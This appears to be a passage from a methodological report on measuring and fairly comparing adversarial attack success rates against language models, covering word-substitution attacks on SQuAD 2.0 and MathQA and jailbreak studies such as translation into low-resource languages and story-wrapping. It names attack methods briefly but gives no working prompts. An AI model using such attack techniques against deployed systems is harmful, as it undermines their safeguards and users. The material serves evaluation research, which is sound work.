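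Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested such intervals on simulated data in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which stays between 0% and 100%. For Phi-3.5, the Wilson interval runs from 44% to 100%. For G2PIA on Math, it runs from 33.3% to 57.0%, almost the same as the usual interval.

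Both formulas assume that each question counts once and is either right or wrong. PromptRobust's results on SQuAD 2.0 don't meet these assumptions. Its performance drop rate (PDR) is a ratio of two F1 totals, which include partial credit. Its averages also combine several instructions, each tested on the same 200 questions, so the 2,400 scores from twelve instructions aren't independent.

The bootstrap can handle both problems. A program draws 200 questions at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and keeps all the scores for each question together. It recalculates the average PDR, repeats the whole process thousands of times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results. To account for the choice of instructions, it resamples those too. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average but accepts it for complicated measures like this one. Bowyer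 and colleagues found that it also gives intervals that are too narrow on small samples, so it can't make up for having only a few instructions.

### Testing both attacks on the same questions

Some questions are vulnerable to almost any attack, and others to none. If two attacks are tested on the same questions against the same victim model, this variation affects both and largely cancels out. Only the questions where one attack succeeds and the other fails show which attack is better.

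Suppose a victim model answers 200 questions correctly. Attack A makes it get 138 of them wrong (69%), and attack B makes it get 130 wrong (65%). The table shows three ways these totals could arise.

| Spoiled only by A | Spoiled only by B | Spoiled by both | Spoiled by neither | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 130 | 62 | 0.008 |
| 18 | 10 | 120 | 52 | 0.18 |
| 60 | 52 | 78 | 10 | 0.51 |

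The p-values come from the exact form of McNemar's test, which treats each disagreement as a coin toss. The middle row has 28 disagreements. If the attacks were equally strong, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 10 would occur 18% of the time. To meet the usual 5% standard, A would need to win at least 20.

Pairing also narrows the interval for the lead. In the middle row, the interval for the four-point lead is −1 to 9 if the calculation uses the pairs, and −5 to 13 if it treats the two rates as coming from separate samples.

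The success rates are 69% and 65% in all three rows, but the evidence for a real difference ranges from strong to almost none. Anyone comparing a new attack with a quoted baseline can tell from the two rates that A succeeded where B failed on eight more questions than the reverse, but not how many questions the attacks disagreed on. McNemar's test requires the result for each question under both attacks, which a published percentage doesn't provide.

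Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models on the same questions and found that the standard error of the difference was usually close to that of one model's score. If this rule of thumb also held for pairs of attacks, and AGBS and TDA had used the same 217 Math questions, the interval for AGBS's lead would be 0.3 to 13 instead of −3 to 16. But Wang didn't test attacks, and nothing in the AGBS paper indicates that the two attacks used the same questions.

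### What else varies between runs

A result can change even when the questions stay the same, because the victim's answers vary from run to run, and so do some attacks. G2PIA picks its synonyms and number at random, and the TDA calculation starts from a random point, so running either attack again could produce different text and a different ASR.

Wang separates the variation into two parts:

total variance = variance from the choice of questions + variance from the model's answers

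Averaging several answers to each question reduces only the second part, but that can help a lot. Wang gives an example with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for a model that solves half of them. If the scores are treated as unpaired, another model's score would have to differ by about 11 points to be significant at the 5% level. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

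Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to get steady answers with less compute, unless the aim is to study the model at that setting. At temperature zero, a model that had a 60% chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly will always get it right, and one that had a 40% chance will always get it wrong. The answers to each question stop varying, but scores differ more between questions. In Miller's example, the variance between questions triples.

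For instruction attacks, the choice of instruction also matters. Zhu and colleagues report an average drop on Math of 49% for TextFooler, with a standard deviation of 36 points, and 42% for BertAttack, with a standard deviation of 32 points. These standard deviations describe the spread across both instructions and models, not the margin of error of the average. If one attack's results on one model had a standard deviation of 30 points across the 12 instructions, their average would have a standard error of 30 ÷ √12, or 8.7 points, even with unlimited questions per instruction.

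If a language model marks the answers, the marking adds another source of error, and adding more questions doesn't remove it. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that leaving out factors such as which model did the marking and how its prompt was worded made standard errors 53% to 70% too small in two applications.

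### Questions that share a passage or a template

SQuAD 2.0 has several questions about each paragraph. A model that misunderstands a paragraph may get all of them wrong, so ten questions about one paragraph provide less information than ten about different ones. The loss depends on the number of questions per group, m, and on how similar their results are, ρ, which is 0 for unrelated results and 1 for identical ones:

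design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent questions. With ten questions per paragraph and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 200 questions are equivalent to about 105 independent ones. Miller found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error on one reading test but raised it by only 10% on another. The increase should be small for a random sample of SQuAD 2.0 questions spread over many paragraphs, and larger for a sample that includes every question about a few paragraphs.

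The effect can be large in mathematics. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested a small mathematics model on grade-school problems generated from templates. The standard deviation of scores between samples was 2.7 points when each sample's 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten versions each.

PromptRobust's Math sample has a similar structure, with 160 problems of 20 types, an average of eight per type. At a ρ of 0.1, they would be equivalent to about 94 independent problems. At 0.74, the figure Qiu found for templates, they would be equivalent to about 26, although two problems of one type are probably less alike than two versions of one template. In another test, Qiu found that the extra variation disappeared when the mix of subjects and difficulty levels was fixed. A claim about these 20 types therefore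 doesn't need a correction for similarity within types, but a claim about school mathematics in general does.

### Choosing the best setting on the test questions

Most attacks have adjustable settings. If researchers try several and report the best, part of its advantage will be luck. Suppose five settings all have a true ASR of 70%, and each is tested on a different set of ten questions. The highest of the five measured ASRs will average 86%, which is 16 points above the true rate purely by chance.

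Zhang and colleagues chose AGBS's settings using samples about this small. They varied the search scope (the number of candidate words the program considers) and chose 13,000. For Llama 3.1-8B on GSM8K, that scope had the highest ASR, 90.00%, just ahead of 88.89% for a scope of 10,000. If the sample had 40 questions, as the percentages suggest, these rates are nine of ten answers and eight of nine. The same model's ASR fell to 57.14%, or four of seven, in the main results, while Qwen2.5-14B's rose from 28.57% in the tuning experiment to 77.78% in the main results.

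The SQuAD samples were larger. A scope of 13,000 was best for all four models during tuning, and all four had a lower ASR in the main results than in tuning.

| Model | Best of the other four scopes | 13,000, tuning | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 17.53% | 31.24% | 20.22% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 15.68% | 16.02% | 9.92% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.09% | 29.61% | 6.46% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.27% | 17.79% | 1.10% |

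One would expect a drop like this if 13,000's lead were partly due to chance. Chance alone is unlikely to explain drops as large as those for the two Qwen models, so something else probably differed between the experiments.

Zhang and colleagues say that the tuning questions came from "the validation set", but they don't say whether the main results used different questions. A second tuning experiment, on the similarity target and another search setting, suggests some overlap, because for three of its four models the GSM8K accuracies and ASR at the best setting are identical to the main results. Those main results are therefore probably the best results from the tuning experiment, not a separate test of the chosen settings.

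The G2PIA paper contains a smaller discrepancy. Zhang and colleagues give 0.2 as the default limit on how far the new words may differ in meaning from the originals, which gives an ASR of 46.35% on GSM8K. But their main results for gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 show 47.60%, the same as for a limit of 0.1, the best they tried.

Tuning on one set of questions and testing once on another removes this bias. The older attacks need the same tuning.

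Picking the best result from many comparisons has a similar effect. If a paper makes 20 comparisons between equally strong attacks, about one will be significant at the 5% level by chance. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, can adjust the p-values for every comparison made, including any the researchers left out.

### How many questions would detect a five-point lead?

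Researchers can calculate the sample they need before running an attack. The table gives the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true five-point lead at the 5% standard. For separate samples, the formula is:

n = 7.85 × (A × (1 − A) + B × (1 − B)) ÷ 0.05²

Here A and B are the two success rates, n is the number of originally correct questions for each attack, and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which sets the significance level at 5% and the power at 80%. If both attacks use the same questions, the expression in the outer brackets becomes D − 0.05², where D is the share of questions on which only one attack succeeds. This is a special case of Miller's formula for comparing models. Dividing n by clean accuracy gives the total number of questions to ask.

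| Design | Originally correct questions | Total at 72.30% clean accuracy | Total at 21.33% clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate samples, ASRs of 50% and 55% | 1,560 | 2,160 | 7,320 |
| Same questions, 30% disagreement | 930 | 1,290 | 4,380 |
| Same questions, 14% disagreement | 430 | 600 | 2,020 |

The 14% in the last row is the disagreement rate from the earlier example (28 of 200). 300 questions would be too few for any of these designs. With separate samples of only 64 originally correct questions per attack, as in the G2PIA Math comparison, the true lead would have to be about 25 points for an 80% chance of detection.

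## What controls does a fair state-of-the-art claim need?

A larger sample makes an attack's success rate more precise, but it doesn't make two attacks' rates comparable if they measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues set out general conditions for comparing attack success rates (ASRs). They wrote about jailbreaks, but most of their reasoning also applies to SQuAD 2.0 and MathQA, where it leads to ten controls.

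### What an ASR estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues start with an imaginary medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. These rates describe the people in the trial, but calling the new treatment better also means using them as estimates for a wider population. If the researchers had compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the standard one, a bigger trial wouldn't have made the comparison fair.

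An ASR is an estimate in the same sense. It estimates a probability, α:

α = probability that s(R, P) = 1, for a goal P drawn from D and a reply R obtained under C

A goal is what the attacker wants from one prompt, such as an answer to a request that the model should refuse. The other letters stand for three choices that the researchers have to make:

- s is the success criterion, which is 1 if the reply achieves the goal and 0 if it doesn't.
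- D is the distribution of goals, meaning which goals matter and how often each one comes up.
- C is the set of conditions, such as what the attacker can see, change and spend.

Researchers also have to decide how to combine several tries at one goal into a single result. Counting a goal as achieved if any of 392 replies succeeds gives a different α than scoring only one reply.

Comparing two ASRs makes sense if they meet two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means comparing the two underlying probabilities would support the claim. The trial with two-year and three-year survival fails this condition. The second is measurement validity, which means each ASR accurately measures its own α.

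Validity can fail because nobody observes s or D directly. Experimenters use a finite list of prompts in place of D, and a judge (a person or a program) in place of s. If the judge recognizes real successes at a rate TPR and mistakes failures for successes at a rate FPR, then on average:

measured ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In one of their examples, a judge correctly labels 80% of the replies from each of two models, and the true success rate is 50% for both. The measured ASRs are 60% and 46%, because most of the judge's mistakes are false alarms on the first model and missed successes on the second.

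Real judges can disagree by much more than this. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight jailbreak methods on three open models. One method translates the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu. Its ASR was 96.0% when a program counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and 2.7% when a language model judged how specific and convincing the reply was. Of 50 replies checked by hand, 31 had only translated the request back into English.

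Chouldechova and colleagues make four recommendations:

1. Define what the ASR is supposed to measure.
2. Choose probabilities that are comparable and that would support the intended claim.
3. Check that the prompts really test for the behavior in question.
4. Report the judge's errors separately for each model and attack, and correct the ASRs if the errors differ.

The third recommendation comes from Chouldechova and colleagues' rereading of another team's prompts. Ten of those prompts were supposed to make a model break OpenAI's rules on political activities. They judged that answering would clearly break the rules for one prompt and clearly would not for two, and that the other seven were borderline.

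### From jailbreaks to question answering

Chouldechova and colleagues say their argument extends to other tests of generative AI. The success criterion is easier to define in question answering, because people disagree less about whether an answer is wrong than about whether a reply is harmful. The third recommendation then means checking the answer key, and the fourth means checking the scoring program. The formula for the measured ASR stays the same, with α as the true share of wrong answers.

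Their distinctions between kinds of ASR also apply here. They separate universal attacks, which use one change for every goal, from goal-specific ones. They also separate attacks scored on the prompts used to build them from attacks scored on new prompts. PromptRobust's attacks are universal and scored on the questions used to build them, while G2PIA is goal-specific. The two ASRs therefore estimate different probabilities, even on the same victim and questions.

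Careless rewording tends to raise the ASR of a question-answering attack, whereas it tends to lower a jailbreak's ASR because a jailbreak judge compares the reply with the original request.

The other difference is that the ASR in the TDA and AGLS papers covers only the questions that the victim answered correctly before the attack. These questions are the same for any two attacks on one victim but differ between victims, so the ASR is better suited to comparing attacks than to comparing models.

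Using identical procedures doesn't guarantee a valid comparison either. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that ends up in a newer model's training data. This could easily have happened with SQuAD 2.0 and MathQA, which date from 2018 and 2019. A model that has memorized an answer may repeat it no matter how an attacker rewords the question, which would look like robustness.

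### A protocol for SQuAD 2.0 and MathQA

The table lists the controls that a comparison on these two tests would need.

| Control | Error it prevents | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Same published list of questions | A difference between samples looks like a difference between attacks | Time to check the answer key |
| Same scorer | Longer replies count as wrong answers | Marking some replies by hand |
| Same dated victim, preferably with open weights | A difference between models looks like a difference between attacks | Computing hardware, and no result for the leading closed models |
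| Same target and permitted changes | Looser rules look like a better method | Rewriting code, and some attacks don't qualify |
| Equal budgets, with a success curve | Extra tries look like a better method | Running every attack up to the largest budget |
| Equal tuning | A badly set-up rival looks weak | Sometimes nearly as many calls as the test itself |
| No-attack controls | Ordinary instability counts as damage | A second clean run and a random search |
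| Blind answer checks | Questions whose right answer changed count as successes | Tens of hours of reading |
| Paired intervals | A lucky lead looks real | Almost nothing once the results are saved |
| Released results for each question | Copying and arithmetic errors go unnoticed | Storage, and the altered questions may end up in training data |

For SQuAD 2.0, the team could draw one question per paragraph from the validation set, half of them answerable, and publish the question IDs. The prompt would ask for the shortest possible answer or the word "unanswerable". The paper should report results for answerable and unanswerable questions separately, because an attack that made a model reply "unanswerable" to everything would succeed on 100% of the answerable questions and 0% of the rest.

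For MathQA, the model would choose one of the five options by letter, which avoids disputes over number formats. Before the experiment, someone should solve every question and remove any whose answer key is wrong.

Open weights let another team run the same victim years later, but the weights alone don't determine its behavior. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) describes a jailbreak research toolkit from the Technical University of Munich. Its developers fixed errors in how earlier tools split text into tokens, and the ASR rose by up to 28% on some models with the same weights, data and attack. They also found that a model can answer differently when it processes prompts of different lengths in one batch. With a common batching method, only 19% of Llama 3.1-8B's replies matched those it gave to each prompt separately, compared with 71% after their fix. Some chat templates also insert the current date.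 A team claiming a state-of-the-art result should therefore publish the software version and the full text that reached the model, including the template.

The comparison should use the older attack's rules for permitted changes, as Yoo and colleagues recommend for new search methods. If the new attack needs looser limits, the team can report the results under those limits separately.

The budget each attack gets can decide which one wins. Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that repeatedly rewrites a request with one that wraps it in a science-fiction story. On Vicuna, rewriting led 64% to 32% when it could run five searches of up to five rounds each and the story attack got one reply. When each could collect up to five replies, the story attack led 66% to 16%. The second comparison also cut rewriting from five starting points to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole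 reversal.

A budget should include the number of calls to the victim model and, alongside it, the resources used by helper models. *AdversariaLLM* records the number of calls, time and computation. It also separates the resources used to find an attack text from those used to collect replies to it, because some attacks use almost all their resources on one of these steps.

Tuning matters because many papers run each rival attack at a single setting. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tried nine settings of a jailbreak called PAIR on one model. The ASR ranged from 17% to 69%, with an average of 39.7%. Much of that range came from varying the number of refinement rounds from one to three. But even with three rounds, the three prompt templates gave ASRs of 53%, 55% and 69%, so a rival run with the weakest template would score 16 points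 lower than with the best. Each attack should therefore get the same number of trial settings, tested on questions that don't appear in the final comparison.

The no-attack controls should include a second clean run and random changes made under the same rules and budget as the attacks. The random changes follow Nguyen and colleagues' recommendation to give the baseline as many chances as the attack.

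Scoring errors add up over repeated tries, just as a model's ordinary errors do. To limit this, the team can send each final question to the victim model once more after the search and count only that reply.

For the blind check, reviewers solve the altered questions without knowing which attack produced them. If an attack counts as failed when it changes the correct answer, reviewers only need to see the questions the model got wrong, because the attack failed on the others anyway. On SQuAD 2.0, the same reviewers can pick out replies that were correct but too wordy for the scorer.

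### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A team has a new search method for word-replacement attacks and wants to know whether it beats an older one on MathQA. Both attacks may replace up to five words with synonyms from the same list, and neither may change names, numbers or answer options. Both target the same open model with the temperature set to zero.

The team tries ten settings of each attack on 200 separate questions, with up to 100 calls per question, for a total of at most 400,000 calls. The team also announces in advance that the main result will be the one at 100 calls.

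The model answers 800 of the 1,000 test questions correctly. With up to 100 calls per question, the new attack causes wrong answers on 496 of those 800 (62.0%), and the old attack does so on 424 (53.0%). The new attack seems to lead by 9.0 percentage points.

Reviewers then find that the right answer changed in 56 of the new attack's 496 questions and 24 of the old attack's 424. Counting these as failures leaves 440 successes (55.0%) for the new attack and 400 (50.0%) for the old one, so the lead shrinks to 5.0 points.

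Only the new attack succeeds on 90 questions, and only the old one succeeds on 50. From these pairs, the standard error of the lead is:

√(90 + 50 − (90 − 50)² ÷ 800) ÷ 800 = 1.47 percentage points

The 95% interval for the lead is therefore 2.1 to 7.9 points.

When the team asks the unaltered questions again, the model gets 16 of the 800 wrong (2.0%). After review, random replacements with the same 100 calls succeed on 200 questions (25.0%). Random replacements alone would therefore achieve about half of either attack's success rate.

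The team also runs both attacks with other budgets:

| Calls allowed per question | Old attack | New attack | New attack's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.0% | 18.0% | −6.0 | −8.7 to −3.3 |
| 30 | 38.0% | 37.0% | −1.0 | −3.8 to 1.8 |
| 100 | 50.0% | 55.0% | 5.0 | 2.1 to 7.9 |
| 300 | 56.0% | 63.0% | 7.0 | 4.1 to 9.9 |

The old attack is better with 10 calls, and the new one is better with 100 or more. If the team hadn't chosen its main budget in advance, it could have picked whichever row looked best. If the intervals were widened to allow for four comparisons, the one at 100 calls would run from 1.3 to 8.7, which still excludes zero.

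The two attacks and the random search make at most 560,000 calls to the victim model. The reviewers solve 1,400 questions, including 120 unaltered ones used to measure their error rate. If two reviewers solve each question and each spends two minutes on it, the reviewing takes about 93 hours in total.

The team tested one older attack on one model, so it can't claim the state of the art. The data would justify this sentence:

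> The model first answered 800 MathQA questions correctly. With at most 100 calls per question, the new attack made it get 55.0% of them wrong, and the old attack 50.0% under the same word-replacement rules (a lead of 5.0 points, 95% interval 2.1 to 7.9). Both percentages count only questions whose right answer stayed the same. With at most 10 calls per question, the old attack did better.

### When is it acceptable to quote a published result?

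Running every competitor under this protocol may cost more than a small university group can afford. If the victim model has been retired, as text-davinci-003 has, researchers can only quote the older results.

Missing code is another obstacle. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, describe rebuilding earlier attacks as "often time-consuming and error-prone", because many papers came without code or left out small details. They built a toolkit with 16 published attacks and compared its success rates with those in the original papers:

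| Attack | Victim and test | Original paper | Toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | BERT, short movie reviews | 86.7% | 88.7% |
| TextFooler | BERT, news topics | 86.7% | 79.5% |
| TextFooler | BERT, long movie reviews | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| DeepWordBug | LSTM, news topics | 72.5% | 83.4% |

The toolkit came with its own trained victim models, and its test on long reviews had only 100 examples, so the code may not be the only reason for the gaps. But a new attack that reached 82% on news topics against BERT would have scored higher than the rerun of TextFooler and lower than the published version.

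The best argument for quoting a published figure is that it at least shows what the method achieved when its inventors ran it. A competitor who reruns the method has less reason to fix a disappointing result.

Rebuilding attacks now takes much less effort than it did in 2020. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write working code for 30 jailbreak attacks from the papers that described them. Eight of those papers had no official code. Each attack took 28 minutes on average. Under settings matched to the original papers, the new ASRs were on average 0.26 points higher than the original ones, but individual results ranged from 16 points lower to 20 points higher. The agents got a second attempt when a result was more than 10 points too low but not when it was too high, which may have raised the average slightly.

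The gap averaged 5.7 points, ignoring direction. Three of the six leads in the previous section are smaller than that, so even a careful rerun could change which attack comes first. A team can guard against this by first running the older attack under its original conditions. If the result is close to the published one, the code probably works, and the team can move on to the new conditions. If the original victim model is no longer available, the team can ask the attack's developers to check the code and settings.

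A new paper can quote an earlier result instead of rerunning the attack if the earlier team released its questions and the new paper uses the same questions, model snapshot, settings, scorer, attack budget and permitted changes. If the earlier team also released its result for each question, the new paper can calculate a paired confidence interval without a rerun.

Otherwise, a quoted result can still give useful background, but it belongs in a separate part of the table, unranked, with its conditions beside it. A label for one of the older results in the G2PIA paper might read: "TextFooler, SQuAD 2.0, 78.59%. Quoted from the G2PIA paper. Victim given as ChatGPT-3.5, snapshot not stated. Not comparable with the results above."

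### What toolkits and checklists cover

Morris and colleagues divide every attack into four parts: a goal that defines success, constraints on the text, a way of generating changes, and a search method. Researchers can then change one part and keep the rest fixed, as Yoo and colleagues did to compare search methods.

Researchers who use the toolkit still have to choose the questions, the victim and the budget. Of its goals in 2020, the one for classification would suit MathQA's five options if the victim returned a probability for each. One of its goals for free text requires the new reply to share no words with the original. An attack that changed "10th and 11th centuries" to "11th and 12th centuries" would count as a failure, even though the new dates are wrong. SQuAD 2.0 would need a new goal based on exact match or F1.

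Attacks with the same name can have different settings. Morris and colleagues list a minimum sentence similarity of 0.2 for BertAttack, while Zhu and colleagues required 0.80. According to its documentation, TextAttack now considers 8 replacements per word for BertAttack by default, down from 48 in the original paper, because the full search is slow. A team that runs the default version is likely to get a weaker attack than the original.

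Microsoft's PromptBench library loads datasets and models and includes PromptRobust's attacks on instructions. Microsoft warns that the packaged version can lag behind the latest code and that the attacks also need TextAttack, so a paper should give the versions of both PromptBench and TextAttack. The newest PromptBench update listed by Ecosyste.ms, a site that indexes open-source software, is from August 2024. PromptBench's online leaderboard has rows for "ChatGPT" and "GPT-4" without dates, budgets or results for individual questions.

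Other toolkits build on this one. OpenCompass' *Prompt Attack* guide specifies TextAttack 0.3.8 but uses the current version of PromptBench, so two teams following it a year apart could run different code. The guide covers only attacks on the instruction, which excludes G2PIA, TDA and AGLS.

*AdversariaLLM* and Fang and colleagues' system come closer to the protocol in other ways. *AdversariaLLM* saves every setting and the exact tokens the model received, and it can test an attack after each step of its search, which gives a success curve. It works mainly with open models, and its developers warn that different hardware can still change the results slightly. Fang and colleagues ran their 30 attacks on ten models with the same requests and the same judge. Both systems are built for jailbreaks, so they would need new datasets and scorers for SQuAD 2.0 or MathQA.

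Nguyen and colleagues end their paper with a checklist called "Minimum Record for Reproduction". It includes the success criterion, the list of requests, the model version and settings, every prompt and reply in order, and separate counts of calls to the victim, the helper models and the judge. It also includes a baseline with as many tries as the attack, a check of the judge against human labels, and results for each request so that others can make paired comparisons. They don't claim to have all of these records for their own experiments, and they didn't repeat the full set of runs. Because the checklist is for jailbreaks, it has no entry for altered questions whose right answer has changed. A version for SQuAD 2.0 and MathQA would need to include who checked the altered questions and how many they rejected for each attack.
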